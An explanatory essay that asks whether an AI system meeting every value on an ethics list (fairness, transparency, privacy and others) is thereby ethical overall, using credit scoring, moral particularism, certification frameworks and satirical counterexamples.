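# Whether an AI system that meets each ethical value is thereby ethical

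## What is being asked

Companies, governments and standards bodies commonly judge AI systems against lists of ethical values such as fairness, transparency and privacy. These lists raise the question whether a system that meets every value on one of them is therefore ethical overall. A system's overall ethical standing is the verdict on it once everything that matters ethically is in the count. (It has nothing to do with whether an AI has moral status of its own.)

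Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to estimate loan applicants' chances of repayment from their income, debts and payment history, and lends to everyone above a cut-off. The model has passed tests for fairness, transparency and privacy. Someone deciding whether to call it ethical would probably still want to know what the loans cost, how they affect borrowers, and whether an applicant the model has misjudged can get the decision reversed. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) treats being able to get a decision reversed as crucial, because models may err when they score people with sparse credit histories. The person deciding might also ask whether the bank has any right to decide about people in this way (the philosophers Buijsman, Klenk and van den Hoven use credit scoring to raise considerations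 of this kind).

A lending rule can pass a fairness test and still harm borrowers. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) simulated lending to two racial groups using a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. One simulated rule made the bank approve both groups at the same rate, which is a standard test of fairness. Under that rule, the Black group's expected credit score fell because defaults on the extra loans lowered borrowers' scores. The result comes from a model of how repayment and default change scores, not from tracking real borrowers, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

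### Three values and their measures

NIST, the US standards agency, discusses fairness in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its framework for managing AI risk. Fairness there includes concern for equality and equity and deals with harmful bias and discrimination. A common measure in lending is the disparate-impact ratio, which is the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group. By a rule of thumb, the ratio should be at least 0.8. A bank that approves 60% of the advantaged group and 45% of the disadvantaged group has a ratio of 0.75, so it fails.

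In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) computed the ratio on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. A simple statistical model scored 0.67 even though it had no access to sensitive attributes, and a more accurate neural network scored 0.58. Reweighing the training data raised the ratio to 0.85 but made the model slightly worse at ranking good risks above bad ones.

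The ratio does not account for who would repay. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed comparing approval rates only among people who do repay. There are other measures too, and a model generally cannot satisfy all of them at once. Regulators also differ. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its main credit-discrimination regulation, effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In the EU, credit scoring will count as a high-risk use of AI from December 2027. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that the professional association Isaca is urging lenders to test for bias now, because retraining a model takes months.

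Transparency is the extent to which people who deal with a system can get information about it and its outputs. For someone refused credit, that mostly means an explanation of the refusal. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, distinguishes the kinds of explanation available in credit scoring. Some give each input a weight, for example that being 55 contributed 40% towards the refusal. Others state what would have reversed the decision, such as being 50 or younger. Applicants can't change their age, so a more useful kind gives steps they can take, such as cancelling a credit card.

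*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviews measures of an explanation's quality, including the fidelity score. To compute it, a tester hides the inputs that the explanation identifies as influential and records how much worse the model performs. If performance hardly drops, the explanation identified the wrong inputs. Górski objects that even a faithful explanation falls short of a justification. Telling a woman that a bank counted her age against her, for example, does not show that the bank was entitled to do so.

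Privacy covers the norms and practices that safeguard people's autonomy, identity and dignity, including their control over what others know about them. Its most exact measure comes from differential privacy, which Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, describe as a promise that the outcome of an analysis will be about the same whether or not you contribute your data. Engineers keep the promise by adding random noise. A number, ε (epsilon), fixes how close "about the same" has to be. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

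Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

where M is the noisy procedure, in the bank's case the training of the model. At ε = 1, one person's record can make no result more than about 2.7 times as likely. The guarantee covers the analysis and nothing else: a thief who copies the bank's raw files gets everything.

### Where the lists came from

The bank's three values belong to a larger set. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 84 sets of ethics guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country was represented except through international bodies.

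Jobin and colleagues found eleven principles in these 84 guidelines. No principle appeared in all of them, but five appeared in more than half. The guidelines' writers meant quite different things by those five.

| Principle | Guidelines (of 84) | Some of what the writers had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Publishing source code; disclosing that AI is in use; explaining decisions in non-technical terms |
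| Justice and fairness | 68 | Reducing bias; respect for diversity; a right to appeal; fair access to the benefits of AI |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Bodily safety; security against hacking; no discrimination |
| Responsibility | 60 | Settling legal liability; acting with integrity; whistleblowing |
| Privacy | 47 | Data protection; data security; often no definition at all |

The rest were beneficence (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

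The guidelines also diverged on why the principles matter, whom they bind and how to put them into practice. Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which principles should take priority or how to resolve conflicts between them. This disagreement matters more than the convergence when asking whether a list is enough. Two auditors could both certify the bank's model as fair but mean different things by "fair". One might mean that approval rates are nearly even, and the other that refused applicants can appeal.

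There is also no single agreed list. The EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI contain seven requirements. Agbese, Khan and Mohanani (2023), in *Implementing AI Ethics*, matched these to the eleven principles and listed neither trust nor solidarity under any of the seven. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) describes another survey that found 47 principles under eight themes. Even so, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) found the general principle of "Ethical AI Use" in 68 of 74 national strategies.

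### Necessary, sufficient, and sufficient for what

A condition is necessary for a verdict if the verdict cannot hold without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the verdict. People who agree that an ethical bank must not discriminate, must explain its refusals and must protect its files have agreed on necessary conditions. It does not follow that a bank that does all three is ethical.

NIST distinguishes necessary from sufficient conditions, though for trustworthiness, which need not be the same as ethical standing. It calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness. It also warns that addressing the characteristics on its list individually "will not ensure AI system trustworthiness", since they usually involve trade-offs and some matter more than others in a given setting. It adds that all of them rarely apply at once, so an item on a general list may not be necessary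 everywhere. Privacy, for example, is not a concern for a model that forecasts rainfall without using personal data.

There is a similar gap between a verdict in one respect and an overall verdict. A lender can be scrupulous about privacy and still charge ruinous interest. Checking a system against a list of values produces one verdict per value. Even with a verdict on every value, reaching an overall verdict requires a further premise about what else matters and how the values combine.

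We also have to specify what we are judging. The bank's model maps application data to a score. The bank's product also includes a cut-off, a screen for the loan officer and a letter for the applicant. The same product can have several uses. For example, the bank might use the scores to make lending decisions or sell them to landlords who screen tenants. Around each use there is a sociotechnical system, meaning the model together with the people, rules and institutions through which it acts. For a loan, this system includes appeals staff, debt collectors and courts.

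Most available measures apply at the narrow end of this range. Rismani and colleagues gathered 791 measures from 257 papers and found that 57% assessed the model and 43% its output, with some overlap. Few assessed the full system, and most of those concerned energy use and emissions. No one had traced any of the component measurements to a harm that users later suffered. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out that even ordinary fairness tests assess the model combined with a decision rule, so a bank can turn a pass into a fail by moving its cut-off, without changing the model.

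### Three claims that a list is enough

The sufficiency claim is that meeting every value on a list makes a system ethical overall. It has at least three forms. People often fail to distinguish them, and an argument for one may not support another.

The strongest version of the claim is that meeting some short, familiar list of values is enough, such as the bank's three or the five on which the guidelines converge. One counterexample would refute this, and for the bank's three values it is easy to find. A lender that approves every applicant meets all three. Its approval rates are identical across groups, so the disparate-impact ratio is exactly 1. One sentence fully explains every decision. The rule uses nobody's data, so ε is zero. Yet the lender lends to people who it could have foreseen would default. Hardt and colleagues make the formal part of this point, noting that a model that gives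 everyone the same answer also trivially satisfies their strictest fairness condition.

A defender will reply that the list should have included accuracy or the avoidance of harm. That seems right, but enough additions like these change the claim into a different one, that meeting every value on a *complete* list is enough. If a complete list includes everything ethically relevant, including purpose, effects and authority, this claim is hard to deny. It is also hard to use, because nobody can check a system against the list without first knowing what belongs on it. The claim still has substance, because someone who thinks that values alter one another in combination will deny that checking each item separately, even on a complete list, settles whether a system is ethical.

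The remaining, more modest form of the claim is that a list is enough for a given kind of use, such as consumer credit in the EU. This is probably the easiest to defend, because so much of what a general list omits is already in place. Banks operate under licence, and the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, as Górski notes, limits credit assessments to relevant and accurate information on a consumer's finances. But meeting the list for consumer lending does not show that a model is ethical as a tool for choosing tenants. Anyone who relies on such a list also assumes that AI is an appropriate tool for the purpose, and NIST wants everyone involved to ask whether it is.

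### What it takes to meet a value

People also use "met" in more than one sense. Often they mean that a system has passed a threshold, such as a ratio of 0.8 or, for privacy, an ε of 1 or less, which Near and Darais call the traditional rule of thumb in a talk on their guidelines. Thresholds are easy to check, but somebody has to choose them, and only 27% of the measures that Rismani and colleagues gathered came with an explicit criterion. Sometimes the criterion comes from the law. The ten Finnish software executives whom Agbese and colleagues interviewed generally regarded privacy as a legal requirement, so to them meeting it presumably meant complying with the law. A system can also pass the test for a value and still miss much of what the value covers. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) observes that a model with equal approval rates may still require systematically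 larger improvements from one group than from another.

If "met" means maximised, very few systems meet several values together. Alcarva's reweighted model passes with a ratio of 0.85, but maximising that measure would require a ratio of 1. Privacy has no natural stopping point, because more noise always increases privacy and reduces accuracy, until the model has learned nothing from anybody's data.

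A more sensible reading is that a value is met when it is satisfied as far as it should be, given the others. The bank would then owe its customers as much privacy as it can give without making the scores useless, or wrong for small groups, which the noise affects most. No formula determines how much privacy that is. As Gary Howarth, a scientist at NIST, put it in 2025, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness." But this reading makes the sufficiency claim nearly trivial, because anyone who judges that every value is met in this sense has already weighed the values against one another and made most of the overall judgment. The claim has the most content when "met" means passing thresholds, but that version is also the most vulnerable to counterexamples like the lender that approves everyone.

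Some hold that meeting every value on a suitable list is enough to make an AI system ethical. Others hold that such lists leave out things that also matter, such as the system's purpose, its effects and the authority behind it. A third view is that values change one another in combination, so the overall verdict is not just the sum of the separate ones. A fourth is that a system has no overall ethical standing to establish.

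## The case that meeting every value is enough

The argument for this view is short enough to write out. Applied to the bank's model, it goes:

1. The system is fair, transparent and private, and it meets every other value on the list.
2. Nothing else counts against it.
3. If a system meets every value on the list and nothing else counts against it, it is ethical.
4. Therefore the system is ethical.

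Step 4 follows from the other three, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Auditors can check step 1 with measures such as the disparate-impact ratio. Step 3 is hard to deny unless you think values interfere with one another. That leaves step 2, the closing premise that nothing beyond the listed considerations affects the verdict.

The lender that approves everyone satisfies step 1 for the bank's three values but fails step 2, because the foreseeable defaults count against it. It is therefore not a counterexample to the argument, but it does refute the sufficiency claim for that list, which implies that step 2 is true of every system that satisfies step 1. Someone could accept the argument for one well-understood bank and still doubt that any list supports it for every system.

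### The closing premise

The philosopher Richard Holton worked out the general form of step 2 in his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002). He defines moral particularism as the view that no finite set of principles gives the right verdict in every case. Particularists argue that for any principle, someone can describe a further fact that reverses its verdict. For example, killing is wrong, but killing in self-defence may be permissible, and further facts could make that killing wrong again.

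Adding a premise to a deductively valid argument can never make it invalid. So if adding the premise "it was self-defence" overturns the conclusion "this killing was wrong", then apparently neither the original argument nor any other argument from moral principles was ever valid.

Holton's remedy is to add a premise that he calls "That's it". It states that no true moral principle and set of true facts supersede those in the argument. One argument supersedes another when its facts include all of the other's facts and at least one more, and its verdict is incompatible with the other's. Holton puts the same clause inside the principle:

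- This is a killing.
- For any act x, if x is a killing and That's it, you shouldn't do x.
- That's it.
- So you shouldn't do this.

If the killing was in self-defence, this argument is still valid, but its third line is false, so it does not prove its conclusion. If the killing was not in self-defence, the fact that it might have been does not weaken the argument. Likewise, step 2 of the bank's argument would be false if the loans carried ruinous interest, but not merely because they could.

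Holton defends such a premise by pointing out that nearly everyone needs one. You can't use a guest list to find the most influential person at a party unless you know it includes everyone. A utilitarian who adds up the pleasures and pains that an action causes must also assume that there are no others. This helps the defender of lists considerably, because critics who want to judge a system by its purpose and effects as well must also assume at some point that they have considered everything relevant.

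### Is the premise circular?

Holton admits that his definitions are circular. He defines "That's it" partly in terms of superseding, and superseding partly in terms of "That's it". He thinks the circle is harmless and that we have to understand the two notions together.

Gomes (2007), in *Princípios morais, argumentação e particularismo*, finds another circle, which he calls vicious. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Holton's principle is true of the killing in self-defence only because "That's it" is false there. But "That's it" is partly about the principle, since it states that nothing supersedes the principle. So we can't explain why the principle holds in that particular case without referring back to the general principle.

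In 2006, the philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge proposed repairing the premise by making it refer only to features of the circumstances and not to principles. Gomes considers this promising, although he thinks it abandons Holton's kind of particularism and that an exact, non-circular statement of such arguments still has to be worked out. A defender of lists can easily adopt the repair, because the defender doesn't need Holton's particularism and step 2 already has roughly this form. It is about what else is true of the system and its use.

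Another, simpler worry is that the argument is circular, which seems more serious for anyone certifying a system. To know that nothing else counts against the bank's model, an assessor might already have to know that the model is ethical. Holton answers that these are different claims. People who reject a moral argument often do so because they think it ignores a relevant fact, and they can say which one. In *The Exception Proves the Rule*, Holton adds that many real moral arguments go wrong in this way. That seems right, and it means that step 2 is open to evidence. But the evidence has to come from outside the list. An assessor who checks only the items on the list, however carefully, can't discover that interest rates make step 2 false.

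The premise also depends on a prior idea of what is relevant. Holton discusses a puzzle, raised by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, about adding irrelevant facts to an argument. Suppose someone takes a sound argument against a killing and adds the premise that grass is green. By Holton's definition, the padded argument supersedes any argument that we *should* carry out the killing. "That's it" is then false in the argument for killing, which makes its principle ("if x is a killing and That's it, you should do x") trivially true. Holton's solution is that a principle with an unnecessary clause doesn't count as a moral principle, though he concedes that the details are not obvious. The bank's list doesn't settle which facts outside it are more like self-defence and which are more like the colour of grass, so someone has to decide.

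Holton accepts that an assessor can never be certain of step 2, and considers this degree of scepticism healthy. Thériault (2020), in *Particularism and Generalism Revisited*, argues that the premise helps only where we can establish beyond reasonable doubt that nothing else is relevant. His example is a man who promises to take his mother to the cinema, then lies to her so that he can go fishing with a friend. We can be fairly sure that no further fact excuses him. But the premise doesn't help when a case is too complicated for such confidence, or when new information keeps arriving. A lending model that affects thousands of borrowers for years could easily be such a case.

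A certifier could respond by making a weaker claim. Gomes notes that lawyers in the Coimbra tradition, which much of Brazilian legal thought inherits, commonly end their opinions with *salvo melhor juízo*, roughly "unless there is a better judgement". He treats the phrase as a more modest version of "That's it". An ethics certificate with the same qualification would be easier to defend, but its holder could no longer present it as the final word.

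### Why prefer a list to an overall judgement?

The most practical reason is that other people can check a list. Suppose a bank's managers want to launch a product with a disparate-impact ratio of 0.75. If the test is a ratio of at least 0.8, the product fails, and a regulator or a refused applicant can point to the number. If the test is whether the product is ethical all things considered, the managers can argue that the shortfall is small and that the product does a lot of good. People can also contest the list itself, for example by arguing that 0.8 is too low, which is much harder to do with a judgement if nobody has said what went into it.

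McKeever and Ridge defend moral principles on similar grounds. According to a review of their book *Principled Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they argue that following principles works against special pleading and can correct for framing effects, where the description of a choice sways the person making it. The reviewer goes further and suggests that even a fixed procedure might be worth following in a fairly large number of cases, perhaps as long as people are willing to abandon it when necessary.

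These are good reasons to use a list, but they don't show that the list is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes principles that explain why something is right from principles that are good to follow. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market, but "have a diversified portfolio" is much better advice. A list of values could be like the advice about diversification, in that assessors might make fewer mistakes by following it than by trusting their overall judgement, even if a system's ethical standing depends on things the list omits. A defender might reply that certifiers need only the method with the fewest mistakes. That may be true, but it is a claim about how to run an assessment, and a system could pass the best available assessment and still be unethical.

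McKeever and Ridge start from the idea that some people have enough practical wisdom to judge reliably in a wide range of new situations. They argue that this would be impossible unless a finite number of considerations could serve as moral reasons, and a finite number of other factors strengthened or cancelled them in regular ways. If so, a complete list of these considerations and factors could exist in principle.

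According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that McKeever and Ridge's argument assumes too much about how far practical wisdom extends. Some see practical wisdom as a skill that works across a wide range of situations but can fail in entirely new ones. Even if McKeever and Ridge are right, their argument doesn't show that anyone has written down the complete list. It is probably more reassuring for consumer lending, where people have had a long time to discover what can go wrong, than for newer uses of AI.

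### Lists that include doing good

The common criticism that AI ethics lists are too narrow is fair for lists limited to fairness, transparency and privacy, but many lists are broader. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), by Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, proposes one of the best known. It takes four principles from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. It then adds explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for it.

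A list like this answers many standard counterexamples. The lender that approves everyone fails because it causes harm, and so does the satirical "mulching" paper's fair, accountable and transparent system for turning old people into food. Medicine also gives the approach some credibility, since doctors and hospital ethics committees have worked with the four principles for decades. However, they use the principles to organise a discussion that still requires judgement, not as a mechanical test.

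Including "do good" and "avoid harm" makes step 2 much more plausible, because most things that could count against a system harm somebody. But it also makes step 1 much harder to check. An auditor can calculate an approval ratio in an afternoon, but to decide whether a lending product does more good than harm, they have to ask who borrows, what those people would have done otherwise, and how much a default costs them. Two honest auditors could easily disagree. So the reasons for the view conflict. A list narrow enough to check easily probably leaves things out, and adding items broad enough to cover them brings back much of the discretion that lists were supposed to limit.

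Holton mentions a related objection from Jonathan Dancy, the leading particularist. Dancy thinks Holton's account can't make sense of contributory reasons, which count for or against something without settling the matter. Holton says he isn't sure what to make of this. The objection matters here because the values listed for AI systems look like contributory reasons. For example, the good a system does counts in its favour but doesn't settle how much harm we should accept in return.

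### Certification

The engineering association IEEE runs a certification scheme called CertifAIEd, with published criteria covering transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. A system could meet the criteria under all four headings and still serve a bad purpose, so a mark based on them is best read as a judgment on those four subjects only.

Corrêa and Mönig (2024), in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, cover more ground. They wrote the catalogue at the University of Bonn as part of a certification project funded by the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, and designed it to fit the EU's AI Act. It has three layers:

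| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| Overarching principles | Autonomy; beneficence; no harm; accountability |
| Overall requirements | Human oversight and control; impact mitigation and robust deployment; open development and transparent reporting; privacy, diversity and accessibility by design; inclusion of affected people; democracy and human rights |
| Specific values | Fairness; privacy and data protection; safety and robustness; sustainability; transparency and explainability; truthfulness |

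Several of these items concern more than the model itself. Under impact mitigation, a developer has to anticipate a system's effects on individuals and communities, monitor it in real use and shut it down if necessary. Under democracy and human rights, organisations should avoid working with those that support regimes that violate human rights. A bank that followed the whole list would have to ask most of the questions that critics say lists leave out.

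The catalogue also accounts for systems that should not exist. The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and Corrêa and Mönig's only requirement for any system in its "unacceptable" class is to terminate it. This rule is sensible, and it shows that the kind of system is judged before the rest of the checklist, so excellent privacy cannot offset an unacceptable use.

Corrêa and Mönig call their requirements minimal and don't claim that a system that meets them is therefore ethical. They write that "easy yes-or-no answers do not exist regarding ethics", because most dilemmas depend heavily on context, which changes. They also warn of trade-offs between the requirements and give no fixed ranking for resolving them. They acknowledge that developers can't fulfil many of the requirements alone, since some depend on policymakers. On this approach, a certificate shows that a system has met minimum requirements.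 That is useful to know about a lender, but it is much weaker than the claim that meeting every value is enough to make a system ethical.

Bank supervisors also use lists. In 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks, gave its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. (The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to adopt, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*) Its sixteen components include risk classification, human control, privacy, compliance, performance monitoring, testing, and internal audit with independent challenge (OCC 2026).

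The first of the sixteen headings is "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use". This supports the defenders, because it shows that a working list can include purpose as well as a model's properties. But a bank can define a bad purpose precisely, so an examiner has to ask separately whether the purpose is acceptable. Fairness isn't in any of the headings and presumably falls under compliance. If so, what a bank must do to be fair will change whenever credit-discrimination law changes, as it did in July 2026.

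Professions commonly work this way. Examiners need to treat hundreds of banks alike, and a bank that disagrees with a finding needs to know which component it failed. The examiners don't have to believe that the sixteen components cover all of ethics. Their job is to supervise banks, and other people can still object to a bank that passes.

### What framework authors say about their own lists

NIST's warning that addressing its characteristics individually "will not ensure" trustworthiness is weaker evidence against the sufficiency claim than it first appears. NIST lists seven characteristics: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability; privacy; and fairness. A defender of the claim can agree that handling these one at a time is not enough, and still hold that a system that achieves all of them together, in the right balance,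 is trustworthy. NIST's examples of undesirable systems, such as one that is highly secure but unfair, or accurate but opaque, don't contradict this position, because each system lacks something on the list.

Other NIST passages do more damage to this case. NIST wants decisions to deploy a system to consider the relative risks, impacts, costs and benefits as well as the trustworthiness characteristics, with input from a broad set of interested parties. If the characteristics settled everything, the rest of that assessment would be unnecessary. NIST also leaves the choice of metrics and exact thresholds to human judgement. It notes that a system with fairly balanced predictions across demographic groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities, or make existing disparities worse.

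The EU's expert group on AI was more direct about this in its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out the seven EU requirements, one of the most influential lists of its kind. The group supplied questions for assessing systems, but warned that such a list would never be exhaustive and that trustworthy AI is not a matter of ticking boxes. It wanted organisations to keep identifying requirements and checking results throughout a system's life, and to involve the people affected. It also held that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, and that none of these is enough on its own.

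Lists of values can also shrink. The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), according to a notice on the framework. The revision is in progress. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its old name.

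None of the three topics is one of the seven characteristics, so the revision could keep all seven headings and still change what falls under them. For example, version 1.0 includes equality and equity among the concerns of fairness. If NIST removes equity, a system that didn't count as fair under the old version might count as fair under the new one, even though neither the system nor the people it affects had changed. Similarly, if a model's energy use mattered ethically before July 2025, it presumably still does, whether or not the framework mentions it. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats an official list as complete, because the list's contents depend partly on who has the power to edit it.

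The episode also illustrates an advantage of lists. NIST has published the instruction on its website, so anyone can see which topics the White House wanted removed and argue for keeping them. If a panel making open-ended judgements quietly stopped considering the climate, outsiders might never find out. NIST calls its framework a living document and intends to review it regularly, so it has never claimed that the list is final. A defender could likewise claim only that passing the best current list is good evidence that a system is ethical. That position is much easier to maintain, but it concedes that a system could pass and still not be ethical.

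### Can principles work without a profession behind them?

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made the best-known argument against relying on principles in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). He argued that AI development lacks several things found in medicine, from which many lists of AI principles borrow. Doctors share the aim of patient health and have a duty to put patients' interests first. Their profession has a long history, established norms and proven ways of turning principles into practice. Those who break the rules can lose their licences or end up in court. Mittelstadt also thought that agreement on abstract principles can hide deep disagreement about what they require.

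Defenders have a good reply to most of this: the sufficiency claim is about systems that actually meet the values, and it could be true even if hardly any company ever built one. Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine explains why companies might endorse principles and then ignore them. That comparison is probably much more damaging for a start-up selling an AI companion than for a regulated lender. A bank already answers to examiners, internal auditors and courts, whoever wrote its software, and the OCC's components give the examiners something specific to enforce.

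His point about hidden disagreement is harder to answer. Whether the bank's model "avoids harm" depends on whether the bank harms a borrower who knowingly risked default and then defaulted, and people who endorse non-maleficence disagree about that. Better enforcement would make banks comply with one answer, but it wouldn't show that the answer was correct. Banks also differ from hospitals in that doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, whereas a lender can profit from a loan that leaves the borrower worse off.

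## The case that purpose, effects and authority must also be judged

One of the best-known attacks on judging AI by a list of values is a satire, *A Mulching Proposal* (2019). Keyes, Hutson and Durbin write in the flat style of a conference paper about their work for Logan-Nolan Industries, a fictional company that kills old people and turns them into food. The company first pays the families of volunteers. When it runs short of volunteers, it builds an algorithm that searches social media and communications data for people with few social connections. A computer vision system picks out those who look over 60, and drones collect them.

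Keyes and colleagues audit the system for fairness, accountability and transparency, which were then a standard set of values in research on algorithms. They begin with fairness. In a test on 900 photographs, the system mostly tags white cisgender (not transgender) men for "mulching". The engineers collect data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, transgender people and people of colour, and add it to the model.

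| Group | Tagged before the repair | Tagged after |
|---|---|---|
| White cisgender men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| White cisgender women | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| African-American cisgender women | 11.2% | 51.1% |
| White transgender men | 2.2% | 44.2% |
| Hawaiian and Pacific Islander non-binary people | 0.7% | 47.0% |

The repair saves nobody. White cisgender men face the same risk as before, and the rates for the other 29 groups rise to between 41% and 57%. Most fairness measures compare groups with one another, so they can improve while nobody's prospects do. (Strictly, the repaired system would still fail the 0.8 rule of thumb. Only 43% of Latino cisgender men escape, against 59% of white non-binary people, a ratio of 0.73. More data could presumably fix that, and the system would be no better for it.)

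The original system also gave people no way to object. After the repair, the drone tells people that the system has selected them and gives them ten seconds to say whether the selection was correct. Anyone who objects speaks to a human operator, who confirms or reverses the decision. After a death, the company sends relatives the serial numbers of any food products that contain the dead person. Relatives have 30 days to appeal, and the company offers those who complain a discount on a replacement old person.

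For transparency, the drone lists every variable the algorithm used, including the number of birthday and Christmas cards from relatives, with the person's score on each. People who narrowly escape get the same information by letter. The company puts up warning signs, promises not to sue outside researchers who examine its software, and opens a website where anyone can upload their photographs and see the model's output.

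Keyes and colleagues imagine critics complaining that this kind of ethics "ignores whether murdering the elderly might be morally obscene in principle". They invented the company and its numbers, but a counterexample only has to be possible. Nor does the example depend on the ten-second appeal, which a defender could say is not real accountability. A proper appeal, with a month to prepare and a lawyer, would only establish whether the algorithm had classified someone correctly, so old people with few friends would still die.

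### The sequel

*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Keyes and Hutson, applies the same argument to pluralistic alignment, which is research on making language models reflect the values of different communities. This time, a fictional company sells configurable mulching software. Customers choose a moral template such as "Dignity-First Mulching" or upload their own framework, and a language model selects the victims accordingly.

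The company measures success by how closely the selections match each community's wishes. If a community wants 10% of its immigrants mulched and the model selects 11%, the error is 0.01. In the invented results for six groups in three communities, no error is larger than 0.04. If a community wanted nobody killed, nobody would be, which the company regards as a drawback.

This adds to the earlier satire, in which experts chose the list of three values. Asking the people affected what they value would not solve the problem alone, because a measure of agreement treats a murderous preference and a peaceful one alike. Real systems could combine pluralistic alignment with limits on what any community may ask for, and the satire is no evidence that they don't. In a footnote, Hong and colleagues step out of character to explain that their work "does not intend to argue that all alignment practices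 are evil". They conclude more modestly that if treating the design of values as a technical problem allows technology to do harm, "then perhaps this framing is not enough", which is about as much as a satire can support.

### Short lists and complete lists

A defender can reply that Logan-Nolan would have failed a list that included "do no serious harm", as most guidelines do in some form. But the longer list has counterexamples too. Suppose a software company quietly starts deciding which families get places in a town's public nurseries. Its system is fair, transparent and private, does no serious harm, and may even choose better than the council did, but nobody gave the company the authority to decide. A defender can then require that whoever uses a system has the right to use it, and critics can look for another missing requirement.

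The defender could rule out all counterexamples by adding "does nothing wrong" to the list, which turns the closing premise into a list item. But the claim is then only that a system with nothing wrong with it is ethical. Anyone who thinks a list is enough therefore faces a dilemma, because a short list has counterexamples and a list long enough to have none may be uninformative.

A requirement can probably be broad without being empty. People can judge whether a system does serious harm without first deciding whether it is ethical overall. They can also agree that it does serious harm and disagree about whether the harm is justified, as they often do about weapons. An assessor can therefore apply "do no serious harm" as a requirement, but can't apply "does nothing wrong" without already having decided whether the system is ethical.

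The philosopher Seth Lazar develops a candidate for this middle position in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), which considers when it is permissible, all things considered, to exercise power over others. The power must serve a justified aim, its holders must follow legitimate procedures, and they must have the authority to exercise it. Lazar calls these three standards "jointly sufficient". This claim isn't trivial, since someone could deny it by citing, for example, a worthwhile and properly authorised programme whose staff follow every rule but despise the people they serve.

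However, Lazar's standards differ greatly from a typical auditor's list. They cover only the exercise of power, so they don't settle whether a harmless model uses too much energy. Deciding whether an aim is justified also takes ordinary moral argument, which an approval ratio can't replace. The middle position is therefore still defensible, but as a few broad questions that people have to answer by judgement.

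### Context

In *Ethics of AI*, Buijsman, Klenk and van den Hoven compare three uses of AI to make a less dramatic case against relying on lists.

With language models such as ChatGPT, the usual lists of values direct attention to biased text, memorised personal data, and the energy used in training. They are less likely to lead an assessor to consider plagiarism, students' exam essays, the future of paid writing, or large-scale manipulation. Many lists include autonomy, but Buijsman and colleagues do not classify manipulation as simply an autonomy issue, because they think it can raise ethical problems even where it leaves autonomy intact.

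Credit scoring raises the familiar questions about bias and privacy, but much also depends on how bank staff use the model. Bias can return if staff can overrule a fair model, and reliability suffers if they trust it too much or too little. An auditor who tests only the model won't find either problem.

The third case is a government system for detecting fraud in applications for social benefits. Many of the values are the same as in banking, but they require different things. People who need benefits have a right to them, unlike applicants for a bank loan. A model that wrongly flags one person in fifty might be accurate enough to justify a phone call from a bank, but not to justify stopping a family's income. Paying benefits is also an exercise of political power, so the legitimacy of the decision matters in a way it doesn't for most loans. Buijsman and colleagues point to the Dutch childcare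 benefits affair, in which widespread discrimination, partly by an AI system, brought down the government.

A defender of the sufficiency claim can add plagiarism and manipulation to the list for language models. Buijsman and colleagues consider lists valid and useful as starting points, and warn only that such overviews "should not be taken as definitive lists". The harder problem is that the same value can require different things in different uses. A benefits office can therefore learn very little from the bank's fairness result, even if both organisations use the same measure.

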